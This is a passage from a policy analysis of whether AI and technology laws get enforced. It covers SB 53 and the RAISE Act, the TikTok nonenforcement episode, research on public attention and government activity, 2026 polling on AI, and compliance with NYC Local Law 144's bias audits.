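Nielson partly defends nonenforcement because agencies cannot investigate everything, and some violations are so far from what the legislature had in mind that punishing them would be foolish. He borrows an example from Judge Stephanos Bibas: a rule against knives in schools should not treat a child who brings one to cut a birthday cake like an adult with a switchblade.

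Nielson also collected survey answers from nine federal agencies. Some grant exemptions through an orderly public process. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, receives 400 to 500 exemption requests a year outside its drone program and approves about three quarters of them. But four of the nine skipped the questions about choosing not to pursue violations, presumably to avoid encouraging them. The survey is therefore least informative about the discretion closest to quiet nonenforcement. Nielson concludes that nonenforcement should be rare, and that an agency that keeps granting similar requests should consider changing the rule for everyone.

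### State officials and state courts

*Heckler* interprets a federal statute, and *United States v. Texas* concerns the powers of federal courts, so neither binds a state court deciding whether a state official must enforce an AI law. To compel an official to perform a duty that the law leaves no choice about, a Californian can seek a writ of mandate, and a New Yorker can bring a proceeding under Article 78 of the state's civil practice rules. But much as in the federal cases, a judge normally can't use these remedies to decide how an official should exercise discretion.

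New York's highest court applied this limit in 2018, when Brooklyn residents asked it to order the city to enforce animal cruelty and health laws against the ritual slaughter of chickens in the street. The court refused because enforcing those laws involved discretion. California courts allow more people to sue than federal courts do. A citizen who has suffered no personal injury can ask a California judge to order an official to carry out a public duty, but the citizen must still identify a clear duty.

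SB 53 allows only California's attorney general to sue for its penalties and does not require a lawsuit over every violation. New York's RAISE Act also leaves the decision to sue with the attorney general. A judge in either state would probably refuse to order the attorney general to sue a particular developer. A plaintiff would have a better chance of enforcing a specific administrative duty, such as the annual summary of safety incidents that SB 53 requires from California's Office of Emergency Services starting in 2027. A lawsuit could make the office keep producing these summaries even if the attorney general never acted on them.

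### Disuse and later liability

An American statute normally stays in force no matter how long officials ignore it. In the early 1950s a Washington restaurant faced prosecution for refusing to serve Black customers, under local laws from 1872 and 1873 that officials had not enforced for decades. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the failure to enforce the laws had not repealed them, because repealing laws is the legislature's job.

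Defendants occasionally argue that punishing them under a law that has long gone unenforced would be unfair, a defense known as desuetude. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* reports that federal courts accept it only reluctantly, partly because a lack of cases may reflect a small budget rather than a lack of public support for the law. The defense generally requires at least a decade of disuse, and the legal scholar Zachary Price has proposed 15 years. A new attorney general could therefore revive an AI law after several years of neglect without asking the legislature to pass it again.

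The limitation period, the time the government has to sue after a violation, determines how far back that attorney general could reach. The usual federal period for civil penalties is five years. The default periods for state penalties are shorter, at one year under section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure and three years under section 214 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules, unless a particular law sets its own. If the California default applies to SB 53, then after four years without enforcement, a developer might face penalties for a late incident report only if the violation occurred in the last year. But if the developer still had not published its framework, that could be a continuing violation, which the attorney general could pursue no matter when it began. The fear of future enforcement therefore gives a developer more reason to fix a continuing failure than to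 worry about an old one.

*Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) uses Price's work to explain when an official's promise not to enforce a law helps a defendant. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to testify because officials had wrongly led them to believe they had a right to stay silent. Lower courts have applied this principle narrowly. They sometimes protect a person who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that conduct was legal, but generally not someone who knew it was illegal and relied on a promise of nonenforcement. Broader protection would let a president suspend a statute by promising not to enforce it. Under quiet nonenforcement officials make no promise, so a company has even less to rely on.

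### The TikTok law

The TikTok companies took this risk openly. Congress had passed the law in April 2024, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. It required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app by January 19, 2025. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that still served an unsold TikTok faced penalties of $5,000 for each user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the penalties could total $850 billion.

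Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok ban that wasn’t*, argues that Congress designed the law to depend as little as possible on the executive, since its penalties were so large that they should have frightened companies into obeying. The companies did obey for about 12 hours. Apple and Google removed the app, Oracle and Akamai stopped hosting it, and TikTok closed its American service. Oracle and Akamai restored service that evening, apparently after informal assurances from Donald Trump's side. Even a 1 percent chance of paying the full amount would have given them an expected penalty of $8.5 billion, so they evidently thought the chance was far smaller.

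The law allowed a single 90-day extension if the president certified to Congress that a legally binding sale was in progress. There was no such sale, and Trump's first suspension order, on January 20, did not use the extension. Apple and Google were more cautious than the hosting companies and restored the app in February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to assure them that they would not be liable. Akamai still warned its investors that it could face liability.

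Bondi's letters to ten companies became public in July, when the government released them under the Freedom of Information Act. The letters told the companies that they had not violated the law and could keep serving TikTok. Several purported to give up the government's claims against them "irrevocably." As Rozenshtein (2025) recounts in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Bondi mainly argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's duties over national security and foreign affairs. She concluded that Congress's law should not be read to restrict the president's powers in those areas.

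Rozenshtein objected that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that a law that sets out its one extension so clearly cannot be read to contain an unwritten exception. *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, compared the letters to the "dispensing" power English kings claimed, which let them excuse people from obeying a statute. The Supreme Court rejected such a power for presidents in 1838. On this view, Bondi went well beyond declining to bring cases by telling companies that they could lawfully do what Congress had forbidden.

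No court fully heard these objections. The companies had no reason to challenge their own protection, and outsiders faced the rule that nobody can demand another person's prosecution. Congress could have pressed the president but showed little interest in doing so, which Rozenshtein attributes to pressure from popular influencers and campaign donors.

The issue-attention cycle does not explain this episode, because the law was still in public view when Trump suspended it. The app's huge audience gave him a political reason to suspend it, and much of the attention came from people who wanted the law to go unenforced. An AI safety law could meet the same opposition if enforcing it took away a product that millions of people use every day, though a duty to publish a safety framework would be unlikely to provoke it.

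Trump ended the standoff on September 25, 2025, with an order declaring that a planned joint venture would satisfy the law. The deal closed in January 2026 and left ByteDance with just under 20 percent of the new company. The sale did not cancel the violations of the previous year. The five-year limitations period for the earliest violations runs until January 2030, a year after the next president takes office, so Bondi's successors could still bring cases if her letters do not bind them.

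## Measurements of public attention and government activity, from 1933 to AI in 2026

Theories that enforcement fades with public interest assume that the government responds to what the public cares about. Peters and Hogwood tested this assumption for the United States by counting changes to federal agencies. They used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, to record the organizations that the government founded, replaced or abolished between March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, and July 1982. They found 2,071 changes and sorted them into policy areas such as health, defense and agriculture.

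### Federal agencies and public concern

Most policy areas had one decade that was clearly busier than the others. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, when Roosevelt's New Deal created agencies to revive the economy. Defense, foreign affairs and housing peaked in the 1940s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and health, energy and the environment in the 1970s. Some peaks were sharper than others. Two thirds of the changes to environmental organizations came in the 1970s, but the busiest decade for natural resources had only 29 percent of that area's changes, barely more than the 1930s had.

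Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. For each decade, they calculated how many people named each of 12 policy areas in an average poll. In seven areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four, including the environment and education, it peaked in the next decade. It peaked before public concern only in welfare.

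If the peaks had fallen at random among the five decades, the public and government peaks would have shared a decade in about two areas, and the government would have peaked one decade after the public in about two more. The actual numbers are far higher. But a match does not prove that public opinion moved the government, since the Second World War would have expanded the military regardless of what Gallup polls showed. The pattern is also weaker for new agencies alone, whose numbers peaked before public concern did in three of the 12 areas.

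To find out what happened after a peak, Peters and Hogwood looked at areas that were busiest in the 1940s or 1960s, because their data covered the years before and after. They reported that activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. They took this as support for Downs's view that a problem keeps more attention after its cycle than it had at the start.

They do not show how they calculated the 66 percent, and their counts support it less than they seem to. The "1930s" in their data cover less than seven years, while the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982. They also list education among the areas with higher activity after the peak, but its busiest decade in their count was the 1970s, so there is no later period to compare. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, is missing from their list. Dividing the counts by the number of years in each period gives these rates.

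| Policy area | Busiest decade | Changes per year before it | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Foreign affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The average rate across the five areas was about a third higher after the peak than before it. Nearly all of the increase came from defense, where the Cold War kept activity high. Without defense, the two averages are almost the same.

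"Activity" here also includes abolishing agencies. Peters and Hogwood recorded 11 changes to environmental organizations in the 1960s, and 9 of them were new organizations. They recorded 22 changes from 1970 to mid-1982, but only 6 were new organizations and 5 were replacements. The other 11 must have been abolitions, so closures made up half of the apparent burst of activity in Downs's main example, although some may have been temporary commissions that had finished their work.

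Peters and Hogwood counted organizations, not budgets or cases, so their data don't distinguish an underfunded office from a well-funded one. They also counted by decade, so a peak in public concern in 1971 and a wave of new agencies in 1979 would count as simultaneous.

### From attention to enforcement

The effect of news attention on government aid is hard to separate from the effect of need. A deadly flood gets more coverage than a mild one, but it would probably get more aid even if no reporter went there. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg addressed this problem by using other events that can crowd a disaster out of the news. They studied the United States' response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The Olympic Games do not affect how badly flood victims need help, yet the government was less likely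 to send relief to disasters that happened during them. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

This is good evidence that public attention can affect government spending. Enforcement budgets may respond more slowly, because an enforcement office usually begins the year with about the same money and staff as the year before, while officials decide on relief separately for each disaster.

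Publicity also affects companies directly. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared similar cases on either side of the cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

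Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter found in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022) that after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15 percent. The companies apparently behaved worse when fewer reporters were watching, but the agencies kept punishing them. If enforcement had faded with the coverage, one would expect penalties to have fallen. A newspaper closure is a limited test, because it hardly changes what Congress or the head of a national agency hears about.

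Together, the two company studies suggest compliance could get worse as attention fades, even if the agency keeps all its staff. Publicity can increase the effect of each inspection, but an agency has to keep inspecting companies to find violations it can publicize.

Attention may also matter earlier, when legislators decide how much to leave to officials. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu, 2013) combined responses to Gallup's question about the most important problem with data on 247 significant federal laws from 1947 to 1992. By one measure, laws on subjects that usually get little public attention had 48 percent more provisions handing policy decisions to the executive branch than laws on subjects that usually get a lot. The difference came mainly from a subject's usual level of attention, and much less from the level in the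 year the law passed.

Lavertu suggests that organized groups are content to leave decisions to an agency when they expect the public to stay uninvolved, but want detailed laws when the public might interfere later. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and they do not cover enforcement. If the explanation is right, the laws that the public is least likely to watch also give officials the most freedom to neglect them.

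None of these researchers followed an enforcement office for several years while the public lost interest in its work. Eisensee and Strömberg come closest to showing that the government spends less when attention is elsewhere, but they studied emergency aid. The prediction that inspections and penalties decline in the same way is plausible but still lacks a direct test.

### Americans are worried about AI

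Concern about AI has grown in most of the polls that repeat a question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one in 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently.

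Other pollsters have tracked narrower questions. Semafor and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* describes Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University. Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, has asked since 2020 whether people see mainly potential or mainly risk in AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News question about confidence in the government.

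| View of AI | Earlier result | 2026 result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of more concerned to more excited | About 2 to 1 (2021) | More than 5 to 1 | Roser |
| It does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% | Semafor |
| It will reduce the number of U.S. jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% | Gallup |
| It presents significant risks | About 33% (2020) | 49% | Research!America |
| The federal government can regulate it properly | 39% (2023) | 36% | RealClearPolling |

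The rise has not been steady. Attitudes in the Gallup and Bentley survey improved for two years before worsening in 2026. The three-point fall in the last row is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. The share was 64 percent in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, according to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. YouGov (2026) had found 71 percent in May, and Fox News 59 percent in January. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so the three figures do not form a trend, but a clear majority gave the same answer each time.

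In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Few Americans name AI as the top problem

AI has low salience by Gallup's measure. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone and asked its usual open-ended question about the most important problem. Respondents could name more than one. The most common answers were the government and poor leadership (28 percent), immigration (12 percent) and the cost of living (11 percent). Less than half a percent gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", its nearest category to AI.

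That category reached 1 percent only once between January and July, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table shows it at 1 percent or less in August and September. Yet in a September Quinnipiac University poll that Roser cites, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

Gallup's categories may undercount worry about AI, because someone who expects to lose a job to it might answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts separately. But no more than 3 percent of respondents gave that answer in any of those seven months, so the category cannot include many such people.

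Senior congressional staff had a similar impression. In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent of them chose AI or data centers as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections, and 93 percent chose inflation. In October, Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reported a poll in which about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to put the cost of living among its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted it to prioritize ending the war with Iran. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) named the economy as the country's most important issue, and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

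People express more concern about AI when pollsters give them a list of issues. Blue Rose Research (2026), pollster David Shor's firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year, but found that it had grown in importance more than any other issue over the previous 12 months. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI overtook guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue in the firm's later polling.

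*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of bias. It objects that the firm led with the 69 percent who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, buried a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists, and tested a political ad with a baseless forecast that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. These complaints are fair, but they do not explain why AI would rise in a ranking that the firm repeats. Blue Rose's results probably differ from Gallup's mostly because Blue Rose's list reminds people of AI and Gallup's open question does not.

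### Whether attention to AI will fade

Public concern about AI has not yet peaked by Gallup's measure. When California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, hardly anyone was naming technology as the country's main problem. The legislature therefore can't have passed the law because of mass attention, and the loss of such attention can't be what weakens it. The law depended from the start on a much smaller group of legislators, researchers, campaigners and journalists. If Peters and Hogwood's pattern holds for AI, much of the government's activity may be yet to come, during or after a peak in public concern.

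An issue that reaches the top can fall again quickly. In Gallup's 2026 results, the share naming immigration rose from 10 percent in January to 20 percent in February, then fell to 8 percent by May. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing in February to 8 percent in April and fell to 3 percent by July, although in October most voters still wanted Congress to end the war with Iran. An AI disaster could likewise make AI a leading issue for only a few months.

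AI also competes with other issues for public attention. Techyes (2026) quotes Alec Tyson, the lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, who sees only "a certain amount of oxygen" for the top issues. Tyson thinks people must have a very acute concern about a new issue for it to join them, and he had not seen such concern about AI nationally. In Ipsos polling, more than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats still wanted the government to regulate AI.

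Downs expected public interest in a problem to fade when most people's own lives do not remind them of it. Whether AI meets this condition depends on which harm people have in mind. Job losses could remind many people, and so could the technology itself. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI and 23 percent used it regularly. A dangerous failure of an advanced model could harm almost everyone, but few people would notice anything in their own lives until it happened, so the public could still lose interest in that risk.

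Wide use of AI does not seem to reassure people. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. This could reflect wealth or politics instead of use. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more Americans were using AI while their views of it worsened. But use may not keep growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in February and March to 16 percent in June and July, although two readings a few months apart do not establish a decline.

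Several of Downs's reasons for expecting attention to pollution to fade slowly apply to AI as well. The public can blame a few rich companies, and part of the industry is easy to see. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of midterm voters opposed building data centers in their own communities. In Ohio, where data centers were a campaign issue, opponents of local construction favored the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate race (CBS News, 2026). GZERO Media expected the midterms to be the first in which AI was a "kitchen-table issue", one that affects prices and jobs. New incidents, some of which have already led to lawsuits, can also keep the subject exciting.

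In his essay on AI politics, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects most voters to realize within a few years that AI is important, and he does not predict that their attention will then fade. He argues that once AI becomes a leading issue, its politics will follow the public mood and grievances about other things. If people are worried about the economy, they will blame AI for unemployment, whatever the real reason for it. Politicians will connect AI to their existing causes, as Senator Bernie Sanders has done with his campaign against corporate power and Senator Josh Hawley with his opposition to big technology companies. Support for AI rules would then depend more on inflation than on what AI developers do.

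Leicht also thinks the most serious risks won't easily attract public attention, because warning signs may be hard to read and some effects will appear only after long delays. He therefore advises people who want careful rules on advanced models to settle them with industry before the public gets involved. Campaign money could help, since politicians are often willing to talk about another issue instead. This approach might produce better laws, but officials could also neglect them more easily because few voters would have heard of them.

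Some campaigners answer that companies will spend heavily to prevent any regulation, so only public pressure can produce a law. Leicht calls this a rational response when the industry refuses to compromise. He also concedes that intense public attention is effective at blocking proposals. A coalition ranging from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction defeated proposals for a moratorium on AI regulation, although its members agreed on little else.

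Millions of people with different complaints about AI can unite against a visible attempt to weaken AI laws, such as a repeal, because they only have to agree that they dislike it. They are much less likely to notice if a state office stops checking whether developers report incidents on time. In a poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about job losses. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act addresses these concerns. AI could stay in the news for years while hardly anyone outside the field asks whether officials are enforcing either law.

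Growing concern would still make repeal harder to defend, and most Americans already say the government has done too little. Low public attention doesn't guarantee neglect either. Only about 1 percent of Americans named the environment as the top problem in most of Gallup's 2026 polls, yet the country has a large environmental agency and half a century of environmental law. Inspectors, courts and permanent campaign groups have backed that law for decades, while the AI laws are only beginning to get such support.

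## Audits and compliance counts of technology transparency laws

New York City's Local Law 144 covers the software that employers use to screen job applicants and choose whom to promote. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023, after two delays. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Academics, civil liberties researchers and state auditors have since checked whether the law is working, so there is more evidence about compliance with it than with most disclosure laws.

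### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that a tool will assess them. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is their rate of 40 percent divided by the men's rate of 50 percent, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

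The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, so two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output.

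The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation. The department has relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. An applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether the employer broke the law or just had a person read the résumé. Applicants also cannot sue under the law, as people can under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

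### The search for audit reports

Five months after the law took effect, researchers had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* reports that the students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

The researchers could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, and they coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. An employer without a public report might have used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover the one it had. It might have been unaware of the law, or still looking for an auditor in what was then a new industry. It might have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, or put its report somewhere hard to find. It might also have completed an audit and kept the results private to limit its legal risk.

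The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered, which nobody knows. If it covered all of them, about 5 percent visibly complied with the duty to publish. If it covered a quarter of them, the rate was about 18 percent, and if it covered only the 18 that published, the rate was 100 percent. The last case is hard to believe, since surveys suggest that hiring software is common, but the students could not rule it out from websites alone.

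Employers also have a reason to stay silent. A poor impact ratio in a published audit could help a federal agency or a private plaintiff bring a much larger discrimination case, and Local Law 144 offers no protection against that. This risk adds to the cost of complying, which employers weigh against the expected penalty.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for every report published under the law since it took effect in July 2023. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. By early November 2024 it had turned up 44 reports covering 116 audits. It found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. This gap exaggerates the number of missing audits, since tracking software does not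 always score or rank people in the way the law describes.

Gerchick and colleagues note that the student study yielded 13 distinct reports, presumably because some employers had posted the same one, and that 96 percent of the impact ratios in them were above 0.8. But employers with worse results may have decided not to publish. The reports also leave out many applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that including them could often bring a ratio below 0.8.

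Suppose a tool advances 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women, so that the women's rate is 0.84 of the men's. Another 300 applicants did not give their sex, and the audit leaves them out. If half of them were women, and the tool advanced 75 of the men and 30 of the women, the true ratio would be 0.74. The published audit would put the tool above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 when it was actually below it.

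### The state comptroller's audit

State auditors could examine the department's internal operations, which the researchers could not. The Office of the New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with concerns about hiring tools. Operators sent 75 percent of the calls to the wrong place, so they never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, Hoodline (2026) reports.

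That number is very small compared with the department's record on the city's paid time off law. In 2025 the department received 525 complaints under that law and opened 305 investigations, according to a summary in Hearing Hearings' *FY 2027 Preliminary Budget Hearing*. Unlike workers refused sick pay, people rejected by a hiring tool usually do not know what has happened to them.

Officials nevertheless took the lack of complaints as a good sign. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". The department later told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. But it had hardly looked for any, and most of the auditors' test complaints had not reached it.

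The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. One company could have had several problems, and the auditors called them only potential violations, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department had taken the companies' names from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union on published audits, so these companies had at least tried to comply. The auditors' count does not cover employers that published nothing, among which one would expect more serious violations.

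The department also had a formal workbook for enforcing the law and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when it decided whether companies had violated the law.

### Why enforcement never got going

Enforcement of Local Law 144 was low from the start and did not decline, so fading attention cannot explain why it was low. Gerchick and colleagues note that news outlets were optimistic about the law in the summer of 2023, but the department was no more active then.

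Lack of money and expertise is a more plausible explanation. Mayuga pointed out that the Council had passed the law in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which gave the department no new resources to carry it out. The department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had to write rules for a kind of audit that nobody had yet defined.

But a general staff shortage would have weakened all of the department's work, and the department was active in other areas. In the year before its March 2026 budget hearing, it carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations, and it won $38.9 million from Starbucks under a law on work schedules. With about 40 enforcement lawyers, it apparently favored laws under which violations were easy to recognize and workers could get money back. A case about a missing audit would take technical skill and might only lead to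 the employer posting a document.

Weak drafting made that choice easier. Employers decide whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't produce the leads that a complaint-based system needs, and few came in. The drafting would not have stopped a determined agency, however. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors thought the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department's response supports the auditors, since it attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources, not to a lack of legal power. It did not look for leads itself because it lacked dedicated staff.

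### What the city has done since the audit

The department agreed to carry out 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, monitor the annual audits, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might review some.

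The city has been slow to act on such advice before. In 2023 the comptroller criticized how city agencies governed their own use of AI and recommended changes. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out those recommendations by April 2026.

But the department's leadership has changed since the audit. Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, who had run the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau under President Biden, to lead the department. Mamdani had promised as a candidate to double the department's budget, but his first budget plan proposed $74.7 million, slightly less than the previous mayor's original allocation. His second raised this to $78.4 million, according to City & State's *Mamdani has placed DCWP front and center* (2026). The City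 Council wanted about $110.4 million. The final budget did increase spending on the department, according to FPWA's *NYC Budget Watch*.

The department's staff at first shrank while its authorized positions grew, so authorized positions alone were a misleading measure of its growth. At the March hearing, the department reported 425 employees and 484 authorized positions. A hiring freeze was holding up candidates at the time. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reports that by late May the department had 561 authorized positions but only 409 employees.

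Levine also said the 77 new positions for the coming year would go toward carrying out major new laws. He listed actions against more than a dozen companies, from delivery apps to a used-car dealer, but none was under Local Law 144. The budget could therefore keep growing without anyone checking more bias audits.

By the autumn the department was paying more attention to AI. In a speech on AI in September or early October, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, 2026). In October the city proposed requiring companies with automated customer service to let people talk to a human (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and to expect tougher enforcement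 from a department with more money, more staff and a new research division. Law firms have a commercial interest in such warnings, but the advice suggests that a credible threat of enforcement can get employers to check whether the law covers them before the department brings a case.

The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, through *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Hoodline reports that another bill, introduced after the audit, would create an office to run its own complaint portal and recommend enforcement. None of these steps weakens Local Law 144. If the department starts bringing cases, enforcement will have begun about three years after the law took effect, amid rising concern about AI.

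### What one count cannot show

The students found 18 employers with audit reports, and Gerchick and colleagues later found 44 reports, but compliance did not necessarily more than double. The students searched a fixed set of employers once. Gerchick's team collected reports from employers, software vendors and auditors over more than a year and kept the old ones, so their total could not fall even if many employers stopped publishing.

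The comptroller's audit found that enforcement was poor, but it also can't show whether enforcement got worse in the second year, because it treats the two years as one period. The students did their count so early that compliance could have risen afterward, as employers found auditors, or fallen.

To measure a trend, researchers would have to search the same employers in the same way every year. This is difficult because some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before Gerchick's team had saved a proper copy. If an employer complied in 2023 and removed its report in 2025, a researcher searching in 2026 could conclude that it had never complied. A public archive would fix this cheaply and let outsiders notice when a company stopped publishing.

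### Federal agencies and their own AI mandates

The federal government has published inventories of its own AI more than once, so there is some evidence about a trend. In an early assessment, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford looked for public evidence that federal agencies had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. One order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and nearly half of the agencies checked had not done so, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

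Later counts showed better compliance. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had given complete information. By the end of 2024, 37 agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses. The 2020 act also required the White House budget office to issue guidance on AI within 270 days. The office issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late. When the Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025, it kept the inventories.

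These counts cover different sets of agencies, and a longer list may only mean that agencies were using more AI. Even so, compliance appears to have started slowly and then improved. Someone who saw only the Stanford figures could have concluded that agencies were abandoning the mandates, when many had barely begun to carry them out.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho blamed the slow start on a lack of capacity in the agencies, and the missed deadlines fit that view. Weak drafting is a poor explanation, because many of the requirements named an agency, a task and a deadline. Attention may help explain the later improvement, most of which came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a priority for agency leaders and the White House. That would fit the issue-attention cycle, but the evidence so far covers only a period of rising attention. Nobody yet knows whether agencies would maintain the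 inventories after their leaders lost interest.

### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law required the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used or planned to use. High-risk systems are those that help make decisions with serious effects on matters such as jobs, housing, health care or criminal justice. The department surveyed nearly 200 state bodies. All of them answered that they had no such systems, the news site CalMatters reported in 2025.

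This is hard to reconcile with what was already public. California's prison system used software that scores how likely people are to reoffend. The state's unemployment office had used a fraud-scoring tool during the pandemic and stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims, some 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate. The technology department told CalMatters that it relied on agencies to report accurately.

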